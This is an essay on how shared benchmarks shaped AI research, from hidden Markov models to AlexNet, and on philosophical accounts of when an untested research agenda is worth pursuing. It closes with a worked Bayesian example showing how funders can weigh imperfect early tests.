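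Such models had existed since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson think this was largely because nobody had the computers or the digital recordings to train them properly. By 1987 that had changed. Better hardware probably would have persuaded people eventually, even without the contest. But the contest settled a decades-old argument within two years, and Church and Hestness say that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time.

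Other parts of AI copied the method. Few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. At the main machine-learning conferences, beating the best existing score became nearly a requirement. Church had helped start a series of meetings in 1993 to make room for this kind of research. By 2011 he worried that its success had left little room for anything else.

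### Being new and competitive at once

A benchmark compares each new method with a baseline, the existing or simplest method for the task, which protects readers from empty claims. A study of information retrieval, the science behind search engines, attributed a decade of stagnation to researchers comparing their systems with weak baselines. But a strong baseline has usually been tuned for years. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) argues that someone with an unfamiliar approach has to introduce the idea and rebuild much of that supporting work before the comparison is fair.

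Some tuning applies only to a particular benchmark. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from GLUE, a popular set of language tasks. Researchers discovered that first training a model on one of the tasks improved its results on two others, and later papers adopted the trick. A new kind of model that can't use such tricks starts at a disadvantage, even if it is better in other ways.

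#### Neural machine translation

Lotfi and colleagues' most detailed example is machine translation. By 1997, researchers had published neural approaches, in which a network learns to translate from example sentences. But statistical translation dominated the field well into the 2010s. Statistical systems assemble a translation from words and short phrases, using probabilities estimated from existing translations. Their developers had the software and years of experience with the benchmarks. Neural systems became competitive around 2014 and quickly took over.

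Benchmarks may have slowed the shift to neural translation, but a lack of data and computing power seems to explain most of the delay. Even if a more generous reviewer had accepted a paper on neural translation in 1997, researchers would still have lacked the millions of example sentences they needed and computers fast enough to learn from them. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation, but they argue that an approach that needs many improvements at once gets little credit for the first few.

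That claim is more plausible for the last part of the delay. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips could train neural networks much faster, yet neural translation took about seven more years to win. Part of what it lacked was attention, one of the breakthroughs of 2014, which lets a network look back at the relevant words of the original sentence as it writes each word of the translation. If more people had been working on mediocre neural translators in 2008, somebody might have thought of attention sooner, though they might also have been unable to show that it helped.

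#### Neural networks and support vector machines

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the late 1990s. Many researchers switched to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Lotfi and colleagues say that support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, so the switch was reasonable at the time, but the results were a misleading guide to the future.

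Koch and Peterson put less weight on the scores. With small datasets and slow computers, the main kinds of method were all reasonably competitive. Training a neural network did not guarantee the best solution it could reach, so researchers had to keep adjusting it and retraining. Ordinary processors made each attempt slow, and custom chips cost too much. Support vector machines also had mathematical guarantees that appealed to theorists.

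Some of the pressure on neural networks came from organic evaluation. At NeurIPS 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award for a 2007 paper and recalled the "rigor police" who had kept their mathematics honest. They compared the newer work on neural networks to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied angrily that rejecting methods that work because nobody can explain them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else.

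The decisive contest was the 2012 round of the annual competition on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.3 million labelled images, far more than academic researchers had ever had. A neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it had eight hidden layers instead of three, and 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Graphics chips made it possible to train a network that large.

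This is close to an experiment on what had held neural networks back. Their design had changed little, but data and computing power had grown enormously, and the result was very different. A conference more open to neural networks in 1999 would not have produced that result. The benchmark's builders eased the shortage of data, which was part of the obstacle, by paying large numbers of people online to label the images.

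Still, AlexNet depended on Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, LeCun and a few others, who had kept working on neural networks while most of the field worked on other methods. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network for processing sequences, in 1997. Other researchers rarely cited it for about a decade, but companies later used it in voice assistants. Benchmarks and fashion made such work harder to pursue but did not stop it. A funder might have stopped it by cancelling every project that trailed on the benchmarks of 2000.

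Reviewers have sometimes made exceptions. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues submitted a paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another tries to spot them. They did not claim that their images were better than those of existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues use the story to show how little a benchmark could reveal about the idea, but it also shows that reviewers could judge a paper on more than benchmark results.

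### How much the field narrowed

After 2012 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply. Koch and Peterson found that output on the other approaches they tracked stayed roughly flat, so those approaches made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. They blame benchmarks in part. If a researcher needs the best score to publish, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current winner. Large technology companies added to the pressure because they had the data and computers to make networks bigger, and bigger networks reliably scored higher.

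The retitled paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and neural networks as reinforcing each other. Large networks were unusually good at accuracy, the one thing benchmarks reward. They were also so hard to understand that reviewers had trouble judging them in any other way.

But the field had used benchmarks for 25 years before it narrowed, and for most of that time its methods were varied. Decision trees, support vector machines, neural networks and several statistical methods each had a period of popularity. So benchmarks alone do not narrow a field. They seem to do so when one approach keeps improving as people spend more on it. Some narrowing is also desirable after a discovery as large as AlexNet, since continuing to divide effort equally would mean ignoring the evidence.

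It is easier to show that researchers concentrate on a few benchmarks than to show that this does harm. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with over 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. Koch and Peterson cite earlier work by Koch, which found that companies and elite universities created most of the benchmarks in use.

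Lotfi and colleagues rely on Klinger and colleagues' analysis of 110,000 AI papers for evidence about the variety of research topics. It found that the range of themes had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research. This doesn't show that the range shrank, although it is a little surprising that it stopped growing in a field that was expanding so fast. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the cost of computing and the success of one method also contributed. They also cite a study of 41 million papers, but it is about scientists who use AI tools in their own research, so it provides little evidence about benchmarks.

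### How far to trust a ranking

Machine-learning researchers also put their test sets on the internet and used them constantly, which arguably should have made benchmarks fail. Statisticians advise researchers to keep test data hidden and use it rarely, because anyone who sees the score after every attempt can gradually fit the method to the test.

In theory, someone who has tried i models on a test with N examples can combine guesses that happened to score well and inflate the score by an amount on the order of √(i/N). CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 100 attempts could produce a false gain of roughly ten percentage points. Once the attempts far outnumber the examples, the score may be meaningless. In practice, when researchers built new test sets for several popular benchmarks, they found much less inflation than the theory allows. An analysis of classification contests on the website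 Kaggle found no significant sign of it. Dehghani and colleagues, who review these studies, mention one possible reason: a test with many categories is harder to exploit.

Moritz Hardt, whose book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) is about this puzzle, offers a broader explanation in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He points out that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but model rankings usually do. Models that do well on CIFAR-10 tend to do well on ImageNet, and models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well elsewhere. Researchers built ImageNot from messy web images, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

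This is good evidence that benchmark competition produced real improvements. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar approaches, because these comparisons mostly involve closely related models. ImageNot is also the same size as ImageNet, so it can't be used to test whether rankings change with more data and computing power, as the ranking of neural networks and support vector machines did.

Dehghani and colleagues seem at first to contradict Hardt. They use the term "benchmark lottery" to describe how the choice of tasks affects which method looks best. They took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and ranked the models again on every possible set of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 sets, and the order of the top three changed on almost every set. Another benchmark, of 19 image tasks, had a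 different winner for each of its three kinds of task, which were everyday photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tests of scene structure.

Both findings can be right. Hardt's examples mostly rank models on one kind of task, and he says the stability does not extend to benchmarks that average many different tasks. Many of the SuperGLUE models were also variations on a single design, so small differences could easily change their order. A large lead on a benchmark deserves more weight than first place in a tight group.

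The choice of tasks can still favour one family of methods. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. That suits transformers, the design behind today's language models, because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. Dehghani and colleagues think that an equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged other designs. But having no standard tasks is not much better. Researchers who build recommender systems choose their own data splits and measures, and the ranking of two methods can reverse when the measure changes.

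A score can also become a poor measure of what people want to know. Church and Hestness describe a large gap between how well systems did in academic contests and on the real tasks sponsors cared about. They also describe how work on labelling parts of speech stalled for decades. Human judges disagreed with each other about as often as the programs disagreed with the judges, so the score could not distinguish a reasonable difference of opinion from a silly mistake.

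Hardt thinks benchmarks now face bigger problems. Language models train on much of the internet, so one model may have practised for a test more than another. Testers can correct for that by giving every model the same practice material first. Testing a model that is better than its human graders is harder. Using other models as graders introduces their biases, and when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI companies highlight have become more useful for marketing than for measurement. Many are presented as tests of knowledge or reasoning in general but consist mostly of science and mathematics questions.

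### Ideas that find a later use

Lotfi and colleagues also argue more generally against relying on one kind of test. They borrow the term "exaptation" from evolutionary biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one purpose and later came to serve another. Small bones in the human ear, for example, evolved from jaw bones. Ideas can be repurposed in the same way. The mathematics used to train neural networks appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Graphics chips, now also used for that training, were built to draw images on screens. The attention mechanism was developed for translation and later helped AlphaFold2 predict protein shapes.

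Nobody in 1970 could have designed a test that would identify the thesis as a contribution to AI, because the problem it would help to solve had hardly taken shape. Such an idea has to survive until somebody needs it, but if one kind of score determines who gets published and hired, people will abandon ideas that do not improve the score, including some that would have mattered later. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss an "exaptation tax". A field can suffer this loss even when its benchmarks measure current performance perfectly. They think the loss is greatest in areas such as alignment, where people do not yet agree on what success would be.

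Most of their examples were rewarded, though, because they met a different community's standards. People bought graphics chips to play games, attention improved translations straight away, and the thesis was a contribution to numerical analysis. These cases are a good argument for having many communities with different standards, but a weaker one for supporting work that meets nobody's standard, and Lotfi and colleagues do not ask for that. The LSTM and the neural networks of the 1990s fit their account better.

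An obvious objection is that a research culture devoted to benchmarks has been very successful, producing AlphaFold and large language models. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks helped researchers choose well among existing ideas, many of which earlier researchers had developed without much reward. The history of neural networks supports that reply, but the benchmark era also produced new ideas, including attention and the transformer.

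Critics can also object that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost. Every example in the paper is an idea that eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues admit this and compare their position to that of conservationists, who can't say which extinct species would have proved essential but still have good reason to protect many species. The comparison is limited because a published idea, unlike an extinct species, can sit in a library until someone uses it, as hidden Markov models more or less did from the 1960s to the 1980s. So neglect may usually delay an idea rather than destroy it. The delay can still be serious, especially if the people who knew how to make a method work have retired or moved on.

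Lotfi and colleagues argue that too much variety would only make the field somewhat less efficient, whereas too little could filter out what it most needs. But funding neglected ideas takes money from other work, and most neglected ideas probably deserve their neglect. Lotfi and colleagues say they can't tell which ones are the exceptions, and they suggest support with a time limit.

### When the same test became informative

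Benchmarks held neural networks back until a strong result on one showed their value. Hidden Markov models had a similar history, except that theorists, rather than benchmarks, had held them back. Both ideas were at least about twenty years old when they won a major contest. Ten years earlier, either would probably have lost for lack of enough data and computing power.

A loss in the late 1990s was therefore weak evidence against neural networks. Almost any demanding and poorly tuned method would have struggled against the leading methods of the time, however promising it was. AlexNet's win was much stronger evidence for them, because very few methods could have beaten everyone else by ten points on images they had not trained on. The earlier benchmarks were good for choosing a method to use that year, but using them to decide which approaches deserved any support would have been premature.

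Other methods that lost on shared benchmarks really were worse. Rule-based speech recognition lost in 1987, lost more clearly in 1988, and did not catch up as computers improved. More recordings did not help it much because people had to write its rules by hand.

A funder comparing two losing methods could ask how each improves with more data. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that is behind but improving quickly has a better claim to more time than one that has levelled off. The datasets of the 1990s may have been too small for neural networks to show this advantage, so learning curves might not have rescued them. A funder could still have learned more from the curves than from a single score. Koch and Peterson report that tables of accuracy have since largely replaced learning curves.

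## Judging whether an untested idea is worth pursuing

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan proposed judging whole research traditions partly by how fast they are improving, which is what a learning curve shows for a single method. He thought scientists decide separately whether to accept a theory (treat it as if it were true) and whether to pursue it (spend time developing and testing it).

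Philosophers still disagree about what makes an idea worth pursuing. On all their accounts, it can be reasonable to work on a theory without believing it, but the accounts require different kinds of evidence, and some kinds are much easier to produce for a new research agenda than others.

### Working on a theory without believing it

Many of the nineteenth-century chemists who worked on John Dalton's atomic theory were reluctant to accept it. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, gives the example of Jöns Jacob Berzelius, who worked extensively on atomic weights while publicising the theory's difficulties. He was trying to find out whether chemists should accept the theory. If chemists had all waited for strong evidence before working on atoms, nobody would have gathered that evidence.

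The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that someone who wants true beliefs should normally work on the best-supported theory, because developing a theory that is probably false tends to produce more falsehoods. He thinks working on a less well-supported theory makes sense mainly as part of a division of labour. Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false theory will probably show that it is false, which is worth knowing. There may also be little left to discover by working on a well-supported theory.

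Pursuit is more permissive than belief in other ways too. Cabrera points out in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that it can be rational to work on two theories that contradict each other, even though it is irrational to believe both. Physicists do this with general relativity and quantum mechanics, which are inconsistent with each other in their present forms. People can also work on an idea that is still too vague to be true or false.

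### Laudan's rate of progress

Laudan recommended accepting the research tradition that currently solves problems best, but he based pursuit on a tradition's rate of progress, which is how effectively its theories solve problems over time. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, states his rule as saying that it is rational to pursue a tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals.

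Suppose an old research tradition has solved 100 problems, but only one in the past five years, while a new tradition has solved ten in the same period. Under Laudan's rules, scientists could accept the old tradition and pursue the new one.

Von Eckardt criticised the rule for pursuit, with special attention to a controversy over whether it was rational to pursue cognitive science. The most important objection for young agendas is one that Nyrup takes from the philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt. The rule is based on what a tradition has done recently, but someone choosing what to work on needs to know what it will do next. A new tradition may have good prospects but no record. Laudan remarked that new traditions usually bring new techniques, which tend to produce results quickly. Even if so, this applies equally to good and bad new traditions, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

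The rate of progress also depends on how many people are working on an idea. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity, which stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when it was outside the mainstream of physics, and then revived. This counts against treating fast progress as a requirement for pursuing an idea. Laudan treated it only as a sufficient condition, so in 1935 his rule would have given physicists no reason either to abandon general relativity or to continue working on it.

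Suppose a group has spent a year on a new way to detect deception inside language models. To meet Laudan's standard, the group would have to list the problems it had solved that year and show that its rivals had solved fewer. It might not have solved any yet. Even if it had, a rival school in a pre-paradigmatic field could dismiss them all as unimportant.

### Signs of promise

In *Indices of Theory Promise*, Whitt looked for several signs that a theory is promising. Duerr and Fischer summarise her criteria as empirical fertility and conceptual viability. Roughly, researchers should ask whether the theory opens up new findings and whether its concepts are good enough to work with.

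In an earlier paper, *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal*, Whitt (1988) considers three ways a theory can gain better concepts for solving empirical problems. Researchers can refine the concepts it already has, borrow some from another field, or use the theory to bring together findings that had seemed unrelated.

A group can refine its concepts before it has a method that works. Researchers studying deception, for example, might show that they used to count every false answer as deceptive but can now separate lies from honest mistakes. A reviewer could then judge whether the new definition is better than the old one. This evidence is limited, because a group can refine its concepts for years without learning anything about real models.

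Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, tie pursuit more closely to eventual acceptance. They start from coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with and supports other beliefs, and argue that a theory is worth pursuing to the extent that it is potentially justified. They look for potential consistency, explanatory power and "inferential density" (close connections among the theory's claims). They also require a programmatic character. *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, also by Šešelja and Straßer, describes this as signs that research can continue despite the theory's current failures and make progress on them.

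Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer say in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that whether to accept a theory depends on what it cannot explain as well as what it can, whereas in deciding whether to pursue it, its failures matter less than the plans for developing it. If the deception detector misses half of all lies, a reviewer using this account would need more than a promise to improve it. The group could still make a good case by explaining which lies the detector misses, why it probably misses them and how to test that explanation.

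Šešelja and Straßer support such theories partly because accepted theories sometimes run into serious trouble, and scientists should not face a crisis without alternatives. Nyrup objects that their account overlooks research meant to show that a theory is false. Such research can be valuable even if the theory has no chance of being accepted.

### Weighing what researchers might learn against the cost

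The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in a flood, while checking each one takes time, energy and money. He concluded that choosing among them was a question of economy. The physicist Steven Weinberg described the same difficulty a century later. He received about fifty papers a week and had to decide which ideas were worth pursuing without giving most of them a fair hearing.

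Nyrup builds on Peirce's view to argue that whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing depends on how much people can expect to learn from pursuing it and whether that is an efficient use of limited resources. He also writes this criterion as a formula that weights the value of each outcome by its probability, though people usually have to estimate both roughly.

Under this criterion, learning that an idea is wrong counts as a benefit of pursuing it. In the late 1980s, physicists tested the hypothesis of a "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as conclusively refuted. Nyrup recounts that some of them continued the experiments anyway. The equipment was already set up, so the work was cheap, and it could still reveal other departures from Newton's law of gravitation or help the physicists improve their techniques.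 Unlike most examples in this debate, this one involves an idea that failed.

A prediction can also be worth testing because either result would be interesting. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry implied that oxygen could be extracted from every acid. The philosopher Alan Musgrave argued that this prediction would have been worth investigating even if it was false, because its failure would also have been a discovery. Physicists made a similar case for the Large Hadron Collider, where they expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the Higgs boson.

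To meet this standard, the deception group would need to say what people would learn if its next experiment failed. A test of whether models represent their own statements as false could be informative even if nobody built a working detector. If the experiment could fail for many reasons that the group couldn't tell apart, it would be a much worse use of the money.

It is hard to weigh a project's cost against what it would teach, because there is no obvious way to convert money into knowledge. One of Nyrup's suggestions is to fix a budget and look for the set of projects that would teach people the most. Šešelja and colleagues show that this set may leave out one of the best projects. If a very promising project would use up the whole budget, a funder may do better to support another very promising project together with a slightly less promising one.

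#### The virtue-economic account

Duerr and Fischer also compare gains and costs, but they give evaluators more guidance about what to look for. Their "virtue-economic" account uses theoretical virtues, the features that scientists value in a theory, such as accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena. A theory should already have the important virtues before scientists accept it, but an idea can be worth pursuing if it is likely to develop them. Between two ideas, researchers should pursue the one with the better balance of expected gain and cost.

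Duerr and Fischer also use an idea's virtues to estimate how much mental effort it will take to pursue. Simple ideas are easier to work with. If an idea resembles something familiar, people can reuse existing tools, and if it comes with a plan for developing it, they need fewer creative leaps.

Researchers with a young agenda might therefore offer one simple assumption that would explain several puzzling results, along with a reason to think existing mathematics could be used to develop it. They would not have to show that the assumption was true. The account favors familiar ideas, which is reasonable when the goal is to save effort, but an unfamiliar idea would need greater potential benefits to make up for this disadvantage.

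The evaluator has to decide how much weight each virtue deserves. Duerr and Fischer want evaluators to be knowledgeable and impartial, and to check their weights against past achievements they admire, such as Bohr's model of the atom. If the weights would have ranked a great achievement below a poor rival, the evaluator should reconsider either the weights or their opinion of the achievement. Duerr and Fischer expect most evaluators to pick similar achievements and therefore reach similar weights. Such agreement seems less likely in a pre-paradigmatic field, where the schools may not admire the same work. The account also leaves out material costs, so funders would have to add salaries and equipment to the calculation.

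### Continental drift before plate tectonics

In the 1910s, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. His theory explained several things, including why the coastlines of Africa and South America match and why similar fossils are found on both sides of the Atlantic. But he could not convincingly explain what could move a continent, and most geologists did not accept the theory until the 1960s.

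In a 2012 paper, Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber used the coherence-based account to argue that drift had been worth pursuing in those early decades. The theory explained a wide range of facts, which was a good reason to investigate it further. Its lack of a mechanism justified not accepting it yet, but also gave researchers something definite to look for.

The evidence that eventually persuaded geologists came largely from the sea floor. *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) describes the dispute over this evidence. According to the hypothesis of sea-floor spreading, material rises from the Earth's mantle along ridges in the middle of the oceans, forms new crust and moves outwards. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews combined this hypothesis with the idea that some rocks permanently record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, and with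 the still controversial idea that the field reverses from time to time. If all this was right, the rock on either side of a ridge should form stripes with alternating magnetic directions, and the rock along the ridge itself should match today's field. Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently.

When Harry Hess proposed sea-floor spreading, researchers at Columbia University's Lamont laboratory objected that many samples from near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, much of it evidence they had collected themselves, had ages that did not fit the theory. Hess answered that some of the samples were mislabelled or misdated. He was partly right. One piece of basalt was first dated to about 30 million years, but a retest gave 3 million. Other samples of unexpected age kept turning up, though, and geologists later had to complicate the theory to explain them. By then they had accepted continental drift.

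Lichtenstein thinks both sides could have agreed that the samples were a serious problem for the new model, but they disagreed about whether the model had to explain them immediately. The Lamont researchers preferred to start from their own data and avoid controversial assumptions. One of them, James Heirtzler, later recalled that the theories had not seemed to matter much for their daily work before about 1963 to 1965.

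In 1963, supporters of the model could say that it explained magnetic patterns people had already observed, connected separate parts of geology and predicted a pattern that would have been surprising if the model were wrong. These were strong reasons to investigate it, but the samples were a good reason to withhold acceptance. A funder who required the model to agree with every sample could have stopped the work partly because of a dating error. Geologists instead used the samples as feedback, which helped them find both the error and some real complications in how the sea floor spreads.

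Continental drift, like the Leyden jar, is a success story, so it has the same limits as evidence. But it does show that researchers can have good reasons to pursue an idea and, at the same time, good reasons not to accept it.

### The argument over string theory

According to string theory, matter is made of tiny one-dimensional strings, whose vibrations produce the different particles we observe. The theory might combine gravity and the other three known forces in a single account, which physicists have wanted for decades. However, there is no direct evidence for it, and a decisive test would need energies far beyond what existing particle accelerators can reach. The theory also seems to have about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe.

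Critics of string theory have concluded that something is wrong with physics. Lee Smolin explains the theory's popularity partly by groupthink and career pressure. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, thinks instead that string theorists have quietly adopted a new way of assessing theories. He defends three arguments that do not rely on direct tests: string theory has no serious rivals as a way of unifying the forces, it unexpectedly makes sense of things it was not designed to explain, and similar theories in particle physics have succeeded before.

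Cabrera argues that both sides confuse acceptance with pursuit. The critic Peter Woit, for example, is surprised that prominent theorists do not give up on the theory over its lack of predictions and instead "choose to believe that the theory must be true". But the lack of predictions could be an excellent reason not to believe the theory without being a sufficient reason to stop working on it. On the other side, Dawid writes about "trust" in the theory and its "viability", words that could refer to either acceptance or pursuit. When the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked his proposal in *Nature*, they took him to be changing what counts as scientific knowledge.

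Cabrera thinks Dawid's three arguments are weak reasons to believe string theory but much better reasons to pursue it. If a theory is the only available way to explain something important, it makes sense to keep working on it even if it has serious problems.

Separating the two questions would not end the dispute. Some string theorists seem to believe the theory. Joseph Polchinski put its probability at 98.5%, although Cabrera doubts that he meant the calculation very seriously. Smolin agrees that string theory is worth studying, but his main complaint is that it gets too much attention compared with other approaches. Dawid's first argument is a weak answer to that complaint, because a theory may have few rivals partly because few people get the chance to develop them.

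### When promise is easy to claim

Reviewers can check a claim about past results fairly quickly, but they may have to wait years to find out whether a claim about promise was right. That makes promise easy to exaggerate. "Fertility" is especially easy to claim because the word can mean so many things. In *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, Nolan argues that whenever fertility is desirable, some more basic virtue explains why. If he is right, a reviewer told that an agenda is fertile should ask what specifically is good about it, such as whether it will explain more or make simpler claims.

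The criteria also conflict. Copernicus's Sun-centred model explained the planets' apparent backward motion more simply than Earth-centred models did. But it was about as complicated as they were when astronomers used it to make precise predictions, and it contradicted the physics of the time. Lichtenstein notes that some astronomers responded to this contradiction by transferring Copernicus's techniques to Earth-centred models, while others started looking for a new physics. The contradiction was both a reason not to accept the model and an interesting problem to work on. However, defenders of a hopeless idea can also describe its defects as interesting problems.

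Even people who agree on the criteria may be interested in different questions. In the 1940s the geneticist Barbara McClintock studied unusual colour patterns in maize kernels and came to think that genetic material could move within chromosomes. Lichtenstein says her critics had no better explanation of those patterns. Most geneticists were working on other data and other questions. A panel of those geneticists might have found nothing wrong with her reasoning and still funded someone else.

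There may be little to say in general about which ideas are worth pursuing. The philosopher Samuel Schindler has suggested that scientists may pursue almost any idea, as long as they are consistent, behave ethically and do not undermine their other goals. Cabrera replies that scientists usually have reasons for their hunches and can identify those reasons if they reflect. Schindler's view is more plausible for people deciding how to spend their own time than for a funder, who has to turn most applicants down and should be able to explain why.

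A funder can reduce the risk by deciding in stages. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, argue that projects deserve support for how well they respond over time to observations and experiments, to other models that researchers are developing, and to changes in how people might use the results. One of their case studies compares astronomy in Ptolemy's tradition with modern pseudoscientific versions. Both put the Earth at the centre, so the content of the theory alone doesn't show which project is worth pursuing. Penn and Bauer want funders to adjust support as a project develops, with help from philosophers who know the science and work closely with the researchers.

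This makes exaggeration easier to catch. If the deception group says in January that better training data will fix most of its detector's failures, a funder can check in December whether it did. If the group was wrong, it could still deserve more money, provided it learned why and changed its plans. If it gives the same explanation every year without testing it, the funder has a good reason to cut support. But a new group has no record of testing its explanations or changing its plans, so funders have to judge its first grant on the other kinds of evidence.

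### Reasons to expect progress

The distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it can become an excuse to continue anything. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, argued that scientists should favour research programmes that are progressing over ones that are degenerating. Paul Feyerabend replied that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so scientists never have to give it up. Lakatos sometimes accepted this, saying that people could rationally stick with a degenerating programme if they were honest about its poor record.

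Musgrave answered by imagining two roads around a mountain, one usually clear and the other often blocked. An avalanche could block either in the next five minutes, but it still makes sense to take the one that is usually clear. Similarly, almost any agenda might recover, so that possibility gives a funder no reason to choose one over another, and the agenda with better prospects is still the better choice.

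The deception group can therefore ask for another year of funding without showing that its detector works, or even that it will probably work. But it has to explain what it expects to learn in that time, why it expects to, and why the answer would be worth the cost. A convincing explanation gives a funder reason to pay for the research but not to trust the detector.

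## When an imperfect early test improves decisions

A funder who decides a young agenda is worth pursuing will still want to test it along the way, and the first tests will probably be poor. Whether a result should change the funder's decision depends on how informative the test is, how likely the agenda was to succeed before the test, and how much success would be worth. A small model with invented numbers shows how these three factors jointly affect the decision.

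### One funder and two tests

Suppose 10% of the agendas a funder considers are promising, meaning they would succeed if researchers pursued them to the end. Pursuing an agenda costs 1 unit. A promising agenda returns V units, and any other returns nothing. This is a crude version of the economic account of pursuit, which *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) expresses as expected epistemic value minus expected practical cost.

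Of the promising agendas, 90% pass a mature test, and so do 10% of the others. Only 30% of the promising agendas pass a premature test, along with 20% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agenda is promising after it has failed the premature test:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.089

The chance that an agenda is promising after it fails a test is the share of all agendas that are promising and fail, divided by the share of all agendas that fail. Failing the premature test lowers this chance from 10% to about 8.9%, so the funder learns very little. Failing the mature test lowers it to about 1.2%. Passing raises it to about 14% on the premature test and 50% on the mature one.

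Now suppose the funder pursues only the agendas that pass a test. With the premature test, 3% of all agendas are promising and pass, and 21% pass altogether, so the average net return per agenda considered is 0.03V − 0.21. With the mature test, it is 0.09V − 0.18. A funder who pursues every agenda without testing gets 0.1V − 1.

| Policy | Net return if V = 20 | Net return if V = 9 |
|---|---|---|
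| Pursue every agenda | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Pursue only those that pass the premature test | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Pursue only those that pass the mature test | 1.62 | 0.63 |

When V is 20, the funder loses more than half the value they would get with no test by using the premature gate. The gate rejects 79% of the agendas, which saves the expense of pursuing them, but those include 70% of the promising ones. On average, a rejected agenda was still worth 0.77 more than it would have cost.

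When V is 9, pursuing everything produces a net loss, so a funder with no test should pursue nothing and get zero. With the premature gate, the funder gets 0.06, a small improvement.

### When a result should change the decision

A test result matters to a decision only if the funder would act differently after a pass than after a failure. An agenda that passes the premature test has a 1-in-7 chance of being promising, so it is worth pursuing if V is more than 7. An agenda that fails has a 7-in-79 chance, so it is worth pursuing if V is more than about 11.3. The result therefore matters only when V is between those values, where the funder should continue after a pass and stop after a failure. Whatever the result, the funder should continue if V is above that range and stop if it is below.

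Within that range, the premature test adds only 0.09 units per agenda at most, when V is 10. The mature test should change the decision whenever V is between 2 and 82.

The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision for someone who uses it sensibly, which can include ignoring it. At V = 20, the funder could run the premature test, pursue the agenda whatever the result, and still expect the full 1.00. The loss of 0.61 comes from the rule that a failure must end the work. If the funder used the same test as feedback instead, it would avoid that loss, and the researchers might learn what to fix.

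Doctors reason in a similar way about when to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains a method that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for patients who may have a disease. If the disease is unlikely enough, the doctor should send the patient home, and if it is likely enough, the doctor should start treatment, whatever a test would show. The test is useful only for patients in between, and how wide that range is depends on the test's accuracy and the harm of each kind of mistake.

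The same equations apply to agendas. If V is 20, the premature test should change the funder's decision only when the agenda's initial chance of success is between about 3.4% and 5.7%. For the mature test, the range is about 0.6% to 32%.

The comparison changes if the funder can't afford every agenda worth pursuing. Suppose V is 20 and the funder has 100 agendas but money for only 21. Choosing 21 at random brings an expected net return of 21 units, while choosing the 21 or so that passed the premature test brings about 39. So a weak test can be a reasonable way to rank applicants when the alternative is choosing at random. It does harm when the funder rejects an agenda for failing the test and has no better use for the money.

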